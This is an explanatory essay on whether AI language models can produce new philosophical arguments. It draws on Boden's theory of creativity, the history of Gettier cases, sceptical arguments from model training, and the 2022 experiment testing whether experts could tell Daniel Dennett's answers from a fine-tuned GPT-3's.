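# Can AI Systems Produce New Philosophical Arguments?

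## What counts as a new philosophical argument

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce new philosophical arguments is currently a question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train a language model on a very large body of writing, its training text, until it can continue a passage with plausible next words. They then train most of the models that the public uses to answer questions and solve problems. Engineers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text. One team fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked experts to tell its answers from his.

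In philosophy, an argument is a set of claims (the premises) that someone offers as reasons for a further claim (the conclusion). An argument can be one that nobody has written before even if it was made by recombination, which means joining or transferring parts of existing arguments. Language models learn from arguments that people have already written, so a sceptic may suspect that all their output is recombination. But human philosophers also work with inherited concepts, patterns of inference and examples, most of which they took from teachers and books. Finding old parts in an argument therefore does little to show whether the argument is new, and it is more useful to ask which parts are new and to whom.

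### Boden's two distinctions

Margaret Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), which reprints the opening of her book *The Creative Mind*, counts an idea as creative when it is new, surprising and valuable. Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is new to its author if that person has not had it before, even if others have. It is historically new if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Historically new ideas are a minority of the ideas that are new to their authors.

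Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. The girl deserves credit for imagination even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden adds that she would deserve less credit if an adult had been steering her towards figures of speech and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. Similarly, a student who has read no theory of knowledge might notice that a person could get the right time from a stopped clock without knowing the time. Bertrand Russell published that example in 1948, but the idea is new to the student, unless a tutor had just spent an hour talking about clocks and luck. Boden's qualification matters a good deal for language models, because the training text may have supplied the key ideas and an outsider often has no way to check.

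The other distinction is between three ways a new idea can come about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Boden insists that people keep a combination only if they can see an intelligible link between its parts, which makes the process different from shaking marbles in a bag. Russell's clock is a fair example. The free textbook chapter *Knowledge*, from OpenStax, points out that it relies on the familiar fact that even a broken clock is right twice a day. Russell linked this fact to a question about knowledge through the idea of luck, since the clock is right by luck, and luck seems to be the wrong way to come by knowledge.

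Exploratory creativity works inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking that some group already shares. She compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road that was already on the map. Philosophers did a lot of this after Edmund Gettier published two imaginary cases against a popular definition of knowledge in 1963. Others devised variations on his pattern, and Robert Shope had catalogued 98 of them by 1983, according to Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* (2013).

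Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think things their earlier style of thinking ruled out. The theory of knowledge has an example from before Gettier. Verhaegh (2025) finds in *Justified True Belief*, a history of the field, that many philosophers in the early twentieth century regarded knowing as a mental act of grasping an object, different in kind from believing. John Cook Wilson held that a person who knows something does not believe it at all. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what one must add to a belief to turn it into knowledge. In the late 1940s, A. J. Ayer and A. D. Woozley argued instead that knowing and believing are dispositions, or tendencies to act and answer in certain ways. A person can know that milk boils over easily without thinking about milk. Once philosophers saw both states this way, they could treat knowledge as belief that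 meets further conditions and start looking for those conditions.

The line between exploring a space and transforming it is not sharp. A University of Sussex course page includes this question for students: in what sense was a new concept "impossible" if the thinker was able to construct it? The question is a fair one given the history Verhaegh tells, in which several people made the change over more than a decade. A reader of only one of their papers might have seen a modest extension of someone else's idea. It seems safer to apply "transformational" to a change in a whole field than to a single argument, which makes it an awkward standard for judging one text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

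### The levels at which an argument can be new

Boden's three kinds of creativity describe how ideas arise, but someone who has only a finished text also needs to know where in the argument to look for novelty. A familiar argument is that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer and it is wrong to cause suffering for a minor pleasure. A writer could change this argument at any of seven levels.

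| Level | A change at that level |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same reasons appear in sentences that nobody has written before. |
| Example | Lobsters in a restaurant tank replace pigs on a farm. |
| Premise | The writer adds a claim about pain in fish and extends the argument to them. |
| Inferential step | The writer reasons in reverse: eating meat is plainly permissible, so one of the premises must be false. |
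| Distinction | The writer separates killing an animal from making it suffer, and asks which of the two the argument forbids. |
| Question | The writer asks whether one shopper's choice changes how many animals farmers raise. |
| Framework | The writer stops weighing pleasures against pains and asks what relationship people ought to have with animals. |

Philosophical writing can be new in its wording, its examples, its argument or the question it raises, and it can be new in one of these ways without being new in the others. A paraphrase changes only the wording. A teacher who invents a story to explain a classic objection has a new example but an old argument. A writer can also borrow a well-known story almost word for word and use it to raise a question that its inventor never considered. A finding that something is or isn't new therefore means little until the person reporting it says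 which kind of novelty they mean.

### Gettier's cases and their predecessors

The best-documented illustration is Gettier's own paper. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, took three pages to attack the following definition. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P; and
3. S is justified in believing P.

Gettier also quoted similar definitions of knowledge from Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. He states the two assumptions his argument needs. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if someone justifiably believes P, correctly deduces Q from P and believes Q on that basis, their belief in Q is also justified.

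In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and by the second assumption he is justified in believing it. Yet he does not seem to know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he based his belief on the coins in Jones's.

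The second case has the same structure but uses an "or" statement. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Anyone can construct more cases by starting with a justified but false belief, deducing a weaker claim from it, and making that claim true for an unrelated reason.

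Cases much like these had circulated for a long time. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), by Jonathan Ichikawa and Matthias Steup in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects several. The oldest there comes from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, around the year 770. Travellers looking for water on a hot day mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot they find real water under a rock. According to the text, they were right by luck rather than by knowledge. (OpenStax credits the case to Dharmakīrti, an earlier philosopher on whose work Dharmottara commented.) In the fourteenth century, Peter of Mantua imagined someone who sees Plato running nearby, mistakes him for Socrates and so believes that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact running, but in Rome. In Russell's case, someone looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to show the right time.

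The kind of example Gettier used was not new. Even the detail that someone reaches a truth through a falsehood appears in Peter of Mantua's work, more than five centuries earlier.

Gettier also did not invent the method of testing a definition by asking what people would say about an imaginary situation. Verhaegh traces its use on the concept of knowledge to Norman Malcolm, who in 1952 published small variations on a story about whether a gorge would have water in it. In one, the speaker guesses correctly for no reason, and in another he remembers recent rain. Malcolm concluded from the contrast that knowing requires having a reason. He also directed the graduate programme at Cornell where Gettier studied, and Gettier's dissertation names Malcolm as the dominant influence on his development.

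Gettier did not invent the framework either. Ayer, Woozley, Malcolm and others had already treated knowledge as belief plus conditions, and in 1952 Gilbert Ryle described such definitions as having "quite a vogue". The first assumption, that someone can be justified in believing a falsehood, has a history too. The philosopher Michael Williams, quoted by Hauptli, argues that on an older model based on geometry, justification meant deduction from self-evident truths, so nobody could be justified in believing a falsehood and Gettier's problem could not arise. Williams considers the three-part definition ancient, while Verhaegh dates it to the middle of the twentieth century, but they agree that the problem depended on a change in thinking that other people had already made.

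This leaves the inferential step. Gettier took a familiar sort of case, set it against an explicit definition of knowledge, supplied two principles that show why the belief in the case counts as justified, and concluded that the definition's three conditions are not sufficient. None of the earlier authors does this in the passages that Ichikawa and Steup quote. Russell's sentence about the clock contrasts knowledge with true belief and doesn't mention justification. He also had no strict definition to refute, since he thought the term "knowledge" was "incapable of precision". The later Indian cases were meant to answer a different question, though at least one would fit easily into an epistemology paper from the 1970s. In it, a person mistakes mist for smoke and infers that there is fire on a hill. Das, who studies the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, explains that the thinkers who discussed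 these cases took a piece of knowledge to be a conscious event in which someone acquires information, and that they were not interested in finding extra conditions that would exclude luck.

In Boden's terms, Gettier's argument looks combinational and, as far as the record shows, historically new at one level. It is harder to establish whether the type of example was new to Gettier. His dissertation is about Russell's theory of belief, so he had certainly read a good deal of Russell, but he may not have had Russell's clock example in mind. The evidence doesn't settle the question, even for a human author with a known education and a short list of publications.

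The case also shows that two people looking for an argument's predecessors can accurately report different results if they start from different descriptions of it. Someone searching in 1963 for "a true belief that is true by luck" could have found the clock example and classed Gettier's paper as derivative. Someone searching for "a refutation of the three-part definition by way of a justified false belief" would probably have found nothing.

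Even a small change, such as a new example within an existing framework, can have large effects. Many philosophers first responded to Gettier by adding a fourth condition to the definition of knowledge, that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This condition handles Gettier's cases about Smith. Carl Ginet then thought of a driver in a county full of barn facades, which look exactly like barns from the road. The driver happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. He has inferred nothing from a falsehood, but he still does not seem to know that it is a barn. Alvin Goldman published the case in 1976, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is one of the standard reasons for rejecting the fourth condition, although it stays well within the framework Gettier had used.

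### Novelty, validity, importance and insight

Knowing what is new in an argument doesn't settle whether the argument is good. Philosophers also ask, among other things, whether it is valid, important, and insightful. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. It is important if much else depends on whether it succeeds. It is insightful if it shows why something is so, or what a dispute depends on, even if someone has made the point before. Another question is whether a test could measure these qualities separately.

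Gettier's argument is new in the sense described above, and most philosophers accept it, but some deny that it works. Anand Vaidya's *The Inclusion Problem in Epistemology* (Blog of the APA, 2016) describes replies that two contemporary philosophers have built from older Asian traditions. Jaysankar Shaw, drawing on the Nyāya school, argues that when Smith thinks of "the man who will get the job" he is thinking of Jones. Smith's belief is therefore about Jones, and it is false, so the case contains no justified true belief. Bo Mou, drawing on the Mohist school of ancient China, argues that Smith's deduction is invalid because the premise is about Jones while the conclusion, as Gettier reads it, is about Smith.

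These replies have some force against the story of the coins. They do not apply to the case of the Ford and Barcelona, where no description changes its reference, so Shaw needs a different answer there. He proposes that justification must amount to some sort of guarantee that the belief is true, and Smith's justification does not. A defender of Gettier can fairly say that Shaw thereby concedes the point, since he replaces the ordinary notion of justification, on which a person can be justified and wrong, with a much stricter one. Still, more than fifty years after publication, philosophers were debating whether the argument succeeded, and nothing in that debate depended on whether it was original.

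An argument's importance depends heavily on circumstances. Neither Dharmottara's mirage in the eighth century nor Russell's clock in 1948 started a search for a fourth condition. Gettier's version appeared when the three-part definition was in fashion among English-speaking philosophers, and it set off what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* describes as a period of pronounced energy and innovation, with no agreed solution to date. Ichikawa and Steup call it "a bit of a convenient fiction" that the definition was ever widely accepted, and observe that its attackers did most to formulate it. If they are right, the paper was important partly because it gave other philosophers a clear target. A referee reading its three pages in 1963 could have checked the logic and perhaps the originality, but could hardly have foreseen the literature that followed.

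Novelty and insight come apart most easily in invented examples. Consider this argument:

> Every free act takes place before, during or after the invention of the zip fastener. Whatever takes place before, during or after an event takes place in time. Therefore every free act takes place in time.

The zip fastener argument is valid, and quite possibly nobody has offered it before, but it is worthless. The choice of the zip fastener is arbitrary, since any event would have served as well. A person who believes that free choices lie outside time will reject the first premise at once, and the argument gives that person no reason to reconsider. It also adds nothing to what everybody else already thinks.

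Suppose two sisters disagree about whether the café they loved as children still exists. The owner, name and menu are the same, but the business has moved across the street, and a bank occupies the old rooms. One sister says it is the same café, and the other says it is gone. A friend points out that they agree on every fact, but the first means the business and the second means the place. This distinction is ancient, and the friend may well have learned it at school. It still helps the sisters understand what they disagreed about, which is more help than most historically new arguments give anyone.

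Boden writes that a program can produce new combinations and even new transformations relatively easily. The difficulty lies in stating what makes a result valuable clearly enough for the program to judge its own work. In 2004 a person often did this judging, such as a gallery visitor who picked the most pleasing of several machine-made images. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) holds that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, and treats whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question that science cannot answer. Her point about judging value suggests that producing many unprecedented arguments would be weak evidence of philosophical ability, since a program could produce zip-fastener arguments endlessly.

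The history of Gettier's problem also offers an example of insight without novelty. Gettier's paper shows that the definition fails but explains why only briefly. Matthias Steup later gave a clearer explanation in a textbook that Hauptli quotes. Steup distinguishes a lucky guess, where a person's evidence did not make the belief likely to be true, from a lucky truth, where the evidence was good but the facts made the belief unlikely to come out true. Justification protects against lucky guesses but not lucky truths, and Smith's belief about the ten coins is a lucky truth. Gettier had already refuted the definition, but a reader who has struggled with Smith's case may well learn more from Steup's distinction than from yet another counterexample.

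## Arguments from how language models are built

Some people who doubt that a language model could produce a new philosophical argument did not reach that view by reading what models write. They reason from how engineers make them. In steps, the reasoning is:

1. A language model learns patterns in text that people have already written.
2. Anything it generates from those patterns is recombination.
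3. Recombination is not originality.
4. Therefore, nothing a language model generates is original.

If this works, nobody needs to examine the output, and the conclusion covers next year's models as well as this year's.

The claim about learning from existing text describes the initial stage of training fairly well. A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cat is on the", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. At first these probabilities are no better than chance. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the model slightly to make the token that the human author wrote more likely. After billions of adjustments, the model can write fluently by producing one probable token after another. *Why AI can't take over creative writing*, an article from the University of British Columbia, suggests that this can be seen as "plagiarism,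 one word at a time". A word is probable because many authors used it in similar contexts, so choosing it is like copying it from one of them.

That description fits individual words better than whole texts. Every word in Gettier's paper had appeared in similar contexts before 1963, but nobody had written them in that order. Still, there is some evidence that training on existing text pulls a model's ideas towards what already exists. In *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), researchers trained small models from scratch on text with one topic removed, then asked them for ideas about that topic. On dental hygiene, these models' ideas were more novel but less feasible than those of an ordinary model, which tended to suggest things like adding Bluetooth to a toothbrush. The result is only weak evidence, because the models were tiny by current standards and the topic was simple.

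### Blockhead

The most extreme sceptical view is that a model only copies. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does this. A large and clever team spends many years writing a sensible reply to everything an interrogator might say, and the machine looks up the right reply each time. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from an adult's, but most philosophers agree that the machine, now usually called Blockhead, would not be intelligent. It would not be original either, because the credit for any new argument in its replies would belong to someone on the team.

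Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis, meaning the explanation to accept unless evidence rules it out. They concede that networks of this general kind can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no pattern to learn, and that lawsuits have documented models reproducing long passages of copyrighted text. A model that answers a famous exam question well may simply have seen the answer.

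The best evidence against Blockhead comes from experiments in which researchers control the training examples. In one, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The researchers then test it on combinations left out of training, for which a lookup machine would have no stored reply. Early networks did poorly. Many later ones, which share the basic design of today's language models, reached good or perfect accuracy, sometimes after researchers adjusted the design or added training examples. Millière and Buckner also explain why training a model to predict text might lead it to do more than memorize. A model could continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 by storing every such series in its training text, but representing "prime numbers" takes less memory. They conclude that models can blend patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce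 genuinely new output.

The point that language models blend patterns is a good reply to the charge that they copy, but blending is still recombination. An argument can also be borrowed without sharing a phrase with its source. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, holds that most of what models generate is recombination rather than copying, and warns that publishers worry too much about verbatim text and too little about uncredited paraphrase and copied argument structure. That warning is important in philosophy, where an argument's structure is often the whole contribution.

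Millière and Buckner also name a mistake that they think has clouded the debate, the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic commits it by describing a system in humble terms and inferring that it cannot have some impressive ability. The same reasoning would show that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a bad argument unless the critic shows that a next-word predictor cannot do the thing in question.

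### Attempts to prove a limit

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has tried to show exactly that. According to a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), where he works, he calculated that the creativity of language models cannot exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the level of an average person. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the derivation. Cropley defines creativity (C) as effectiveness (E) multiplied by novelty (N). If a model completes "The cat sat on the" with "mat", the word is effective but entirely expected. If it chooses "growling cloud", the result is novel but probably nonsense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness, N = 1 − E, which gives

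C = E × (1 − E).

This is largest when E is one half, and then C is one quarter.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumption that N = 1 − E. Human writing scored by the same rule would have the same ceiling. The rule also applies to single words, while an argument is new or effective as a whole. "The man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket" contains no surprising word. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares unusual word sequences with human ratings of creativity and reports that some creative expressions contained no unusual sequence and that the vast majority of highly unusual sequences were not creative. So how improbable the words are is a poor measure of the novelty that Cropley's formula requires.

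Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, defend a more modest limit. They accept that systems based on language models already produce new, surprising and valuable results by combining ideas and exploring existing styles of thought. But they argue that these systems cannot yet transform a style of thought, because a model draws its output from a probability distribution over human language and so stays within what people already think. They add that letting the system write its own software tools does not help, because the same model writes the tools.

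Learning a probability distribution over English may not prevent a model from producing transformational ideas, since that distribution covers countless sentences nobody has written, including some that would change a field. Ayer and Woozley, for example, used ordinary English to argue that knowing is a disposition. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from human patterns, and they call testing for transformation an open and possibly unsolvable problem. Even if they are right, philosophy would lose less than it might seem, since models could still combine familiar ideas in new ways, and Gettier's argument seems to do that.

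A more useful approach is to measure how much learning by next-token prediction gets in the way. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, built artificial tasks simple enough that they could check every output against the training examples. One task mimics a kind of pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes it must choose "shoes" and "spies" with the punchline already in mind. In the artificial version, each "parent" symbol has several "children", and every training example lists two children followed by their shared parent. The model has to produce correct triplets that it has not seen. Its score is

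(number of different outputs that are correct and absent from the training examples) ÷ (total number of outputs).

Models that learned by predicting one token at a time scored lower, and repeated training examples more often, than models that learned to predict several tokens together. But they did not score zero, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe the problem as inefficient learning rather than impossibility. They also suspect that the task would be easier with the parent first, because the model would not have to plan ahead. Many philosophical examples, like the pun, require planning ahead. Gettier put coins in Smith's own pocket because he knew how the story would end. A model that can write notes before it answers could decide on the ending first, so the handicap may be less serious in practice than in the experiment.

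### "Humans recombine too"

The sceptic's third premise, that recombination is not originality, is the weakest. People also recombine ideas. David Hume's example was a golden mountain, which the mind makes by combining the ideas of gold and a mountain. Millière and Buckner point out that many philosophers in Hume's tradition have thought that flexible copying from past experience could support full creativity. If recombination excluded originality, Gettier's paper would not count as original, and probably neither would most philosophy.

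Some defenders of machine philosophy go further and say that the machine need not understand anything. A program that joins words at random could by luck produce a sentence that a reader finds new and deep. People already draw ideas from things that have none, such as a river or a dead tree. This seems right as far as it goes, since a text can contain a new argument whether or not its producer understood it.

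The reply leaves out selection. Suppose a program takes a list of 1,000 philosophical claims and prints every set of three as possible premises. There are 166,167,000 such sets. A person who spent one minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would need nearly 1,400 years to read them. The output might well contain the beginnings of a brilliant argument, but whoever found it there would have done most of the philosophical work.

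Lin gives a real example from art. Bennett Miller used an image generator to make more than 100,000 varied pictures for an exhibition. He then used his own judgement to choose about 20 of them to show, or one in 5,000.

A language model is far better than a random combinator, because most of what it writes makes sense. But an argument that makes sense can still be familiar or pointless, so someone has to find the good ones, and it matters whether a model can do that too. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models' assessments of the novelty of research ideas with those of human experts. The models' written reasons were close to the experts', but their scores were not. The models rarely judged an idea to be highly novel or not novel at all, which is a weakness when the task is to find the rare exceptional idea. Models that reason at length before answering did better, so the weakness may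 be shrinking.

Asking for more ideas doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models tend to produce the same ones. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) reports tests in which pairs of models from the same family came up with the same invention 2.3 times as often as pairs from different companies.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

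Reinforcement learning builds some selection into the model itself. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers, or from a program that checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running a piece of code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the availability of such automatic checks as one reason this kind of training became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

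A model learning to continue a passage is always trained towards something a person wrote, but when it learns from checked attempts, it can be rewarded for a solution that no person has written, as long as the answer is right. This bears directly on the sceptical argument, because the model no longer learns only from patterns in existing text.

Researchers disagree about how much this training adds. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes earlier work in which trained models did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but often did worse when given many. On one reading, the training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. This would reduce originality if unusual lines of argument were among the rare attempts that the training discourages.

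Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that the training does create new abilities. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in four made-up algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems tracked the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

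This disagreement is partly about what counts as having an ability. A critic could say that a model that succeeds once in 400 attempts already had the ability, while Wang and colleagues count it as absent because a reasonable number of attempts usually won't reveal it. Either way, the gain comes from chaining steps the model could already perform. This is still recombination, but it produces results that were practically unattainable before, so calling it "mere recombination" is less of a criticism.

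Few checkable rewards of this kind exist for philosophy. A program can check whether an argument is valid once somebody has translated it into a formal language, but the argument about free acts and the zip fastener would pass that check. It can also compare a conclusion with an accepted answer, but most philosophical questions have none. Developers could instead pay people to rate arguments, but training would then favour whatever the raters like, and a hurried rater may well prefer a polished version of a familiar point. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) reports that training on checkable rewards works particularly well in mathematics and coding but struggles to extend to open-ended subjects. Lin similarly says that systems that search for new results using an automatic evaluator have made discoveries in mathematics, but that the method is weaker where people disagree about the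 criteria.

The prominent AI researchers David Silver, a key developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton share part of the sceptic's worry. They have argued that in mathematics, coding and science, AI systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data. Crouse (2025) reports in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* that they want systems to learn from their own experience of the world instead. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be in philosophy, because an argument about free will has no clear result to learn from, such as the win or loss at the end of a game of Go.

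### Strohmaier's sceptical and optimistic positions

In *AI for Philosophy*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous published on 8 October 2026, the University of Cambridge philosopher and computer scientist David Strohmaier set out both sides. The sceptical position starts from the observation that when people ask a model for a philosophy paper, the result is either underwhelming or needs so much help that the model hardly seems worth using. Strohmaier (2026) agrees that models struggle to produce innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor, rather technical points. He adds that some sceptics have an outdated picture of systems that learn everything from their initial training text, but that nobody has specialised these systems for innovation in philosophy.

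The remark about minor points is one researcher's impression, and he gives no count. It is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because Ginet's barn facades were a small point too. It would be a problem if models produced thousands of small points and nobody could tell which one mattered.

Strohmaier's case assumes only existing technology, though he has some sympathy with optimists, who often project the current rate of progress forward. His argument is based on how far answers in one area of philosophy depend on answers in another. A question in metaphysics may depend on issues in semantics, the theory of knowledge or even physics. Shaw's reply to Gettier's story of the coins, for instance, depends on a question about language. Few people can follow every relevant debate. Strohmaier expects AI systems to search across all of them, translate published theories into formal terms and use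 software to look for counterexamples. He thinks the limited inventiveness that AI has already shown in mathematics is enough for this, as long as the systems can work at a large scale.

He expects the best results in decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, where checking is easiest. In other areas, he thinks systems could examine thousands of combinations of views and help show which ones can reach a stable balance with people's considered judgements.

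This is a plausible account of how a system might find an argument that a human specialist would miss. It explains less well how the system would recognise the argument in subjects without formal tests. For example, a counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief must describe a person who has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge. Software could use the definition to confirm that the person has a justified true belief, but it could not confirm in the same way that the person lacks knowledge. A model could rely on philosophers' published judgements, but those will help least with a new kind of case. Strohmaier acknowledges that there are so far no well-documented instances of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

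### Carrying an argument into unfamiliar territory

If the sceptical argument is right, models probably can't apply an argument scheme, a reusable pattern of reasoning, to a new subject. Suppose somebody defines a kept promise as one where you intended to do what you promised and it got done. A student who has understood Gettier could object with this example. I promise to post your letter and intend to, but I leave it on the hall table and a neighbour posts it. This meets the definition, yet I didn't keep my promise. The student has applied a pattern from the theory of knowledge to ethics.

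In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning 2024 competition essay published by the research group AI Impacts, Noichl reported that language models struggled to apply argument schemes in new contexts and to subjects that the literature does not commonly use as examples. When he had several models debate each other, they mostly repeated clichés. His tests were informal, and he ran them on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Opus and Llama 3, all of which are now well out of date.

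The essay also shows how quickly such observations become outdated. Noichl had complained that models could not reliably identify which European countries begin with the letter Q. A few weeks after he finished writing, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. When he asked it to check the essay for typing errors, it flagged the example as misleading because no such countries exist. Noichl still thought his argument held. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether later models can transfer philosophical argument schemes. Wang and colleagues' algebra problems are only loosely related, because algebra has rules for which steps are allowed, while in philosophy it is often unclear whether a pattern fits its new subject at all.

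The way language models are built therefore leaves room for new arguments in principle, but it isn't enough to predict how often they will appear. A model that produced a historically new and insightful argument once in ten attempts could have the same design and much the same training as one that did so once in ten million. Finding out which rate is closer to the truth requires examining what models write.

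## The Dennett experiment: design and results

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports an early imitation test of a model's philosophical writing. Judges tried to pick out text by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, free will and artificial intelligence, from texts that a fine-tuned GPT-3 had written to resemble his. The team collected the results in 2022. GPT-3 is a 2020 model that had none of the later training on problems with checkable answers, and it is several generations behind the models in use in 2026.

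### The pilot models

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, began the project with Anna Strasser of LMU Munich and Matthew Crosby. In one early trial, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind, and had it write posts for titles such as "On Trusting Your Sense of Fun". He published two of the results on the blog in *Two Robot-Generated Splintered Mind Posts* (2021). In another trial, they used English translations of Immanuel Kant's works. Strasser explained in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that Dennett had an advantage over Kant because he was alive and the team could ask him what he thought of the answers.

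Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?*, describe the first Dennett models. Two used a version of GPT-3 a tenth the size of the full one. The team trained them on 13 books and 185 articles, nearly two million words. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand because they expected this material to make the output look mechanical. They then cut the text into pieces, since the model could produce only about 750 words at a time. They also tried presenting each piece as a lead-in to the next to teach the model more about context, but this brought no appreciable improvement.

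The temperature setting controls how often a model chooses less probable words. When the team lowered it, the model seemed to give more bland and evasive replies, such as ones beginning "There is no easy answer to this question".

Strasser and colleagues judged informally that the better outputs of the small models were nearly comparable to what first-year university students might write about Dennett's views. The same small model without fine-tuning did substantially worse. But even the full-size model made mistakes that a good student of Dennett would avoid. The team asked it four times whether Dennett would say that AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, a term for the felt quality of experience. Two replies amounted to "probably yes" and two to "no" or "probably no". Dennett thought that AI could in principle be conscious and that the term "phenomenal consciousness" was misleading,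 even when applied to people. A reply that reflected his position would have made both points, but none of the four did.

Based on these pilots, the team predicted that professional philosophers would distinguish Dennett's answers from the machine's more than 80% of the time.

### How the test worked

For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned the full-size GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, most of his philosophical writing. Dennett gave permission, and the team agreed not to publish any of the generated text without his consent.

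They then asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God, free will and animal pain, and he answered each sincerely in one short paragraph. They put the same questions to the model as an interview. Each prompt was the question, labelled as the interviewer's, followed by Dennett's name and a colon, so that the model would continue with an answer.

The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022) gives the rules for choosing among the outputs. The team wanted four machine answers to each question, all about as long as Dennett's. If Dennett had written 60 words, for example, they cut the machine's text at the first full stop after the 55th word. They discarded any output that ended too early or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett". They also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform. They used the first four outputs that met the rules, whether or not they thought them good.

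The team discarded about a third of all outputs under these rules. The rules were mechanical, so nobody was picking the cleverest answers. But they probably helped the model a little by removing answers that referred to Dennett in the third person, which the pilot models had often done and which would have been easy to identify as the model's.

The 425 participants came from three groups. Twenty-five were experts on Dennett's work whom Dennett, Strasser or both had nominated and contacted. Another 302 followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog. Of these, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The team recruited the remaining 98, who had college degrees, through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants.

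Experts and blog readers took the same quiz. For each of the ten questions, they saw five answers in random order and guessed which was Dennett's. They then rated all five on a scale from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say").

The Prolific participants answered only five questions. Since most of them had probably never read Dennett, the instructions just said that one answer to each came from "a well known philosopher" and the other four from a program trained on that philosopher's works. They could earn an extra dollar by getting at least three right, which someone guessing at random would manage about 6% of the time.

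### The scores

| Group | Participants | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 51% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 24% |

Guessing among five answers would give a score of about 20%. The experts scored well above that but well below the 80% the team had predicted. None of them got all ten right, one got nine, and most got between three and eight. The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, which suggests that deep knowledge of Dennett's work was not all that helped. One reader who had never heard of Dennett commented that a joke in the first answer he saw helped him recognise Dennett's reply to the next question.

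Experts picked Dennett's own answer 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected if they had been unable to tell it from the four machine answers to each question. The other 49% of their choices were spread over those four answers, an average of about 12% each. Dennett's answer was therefore about four times as popular as the average machine answer.

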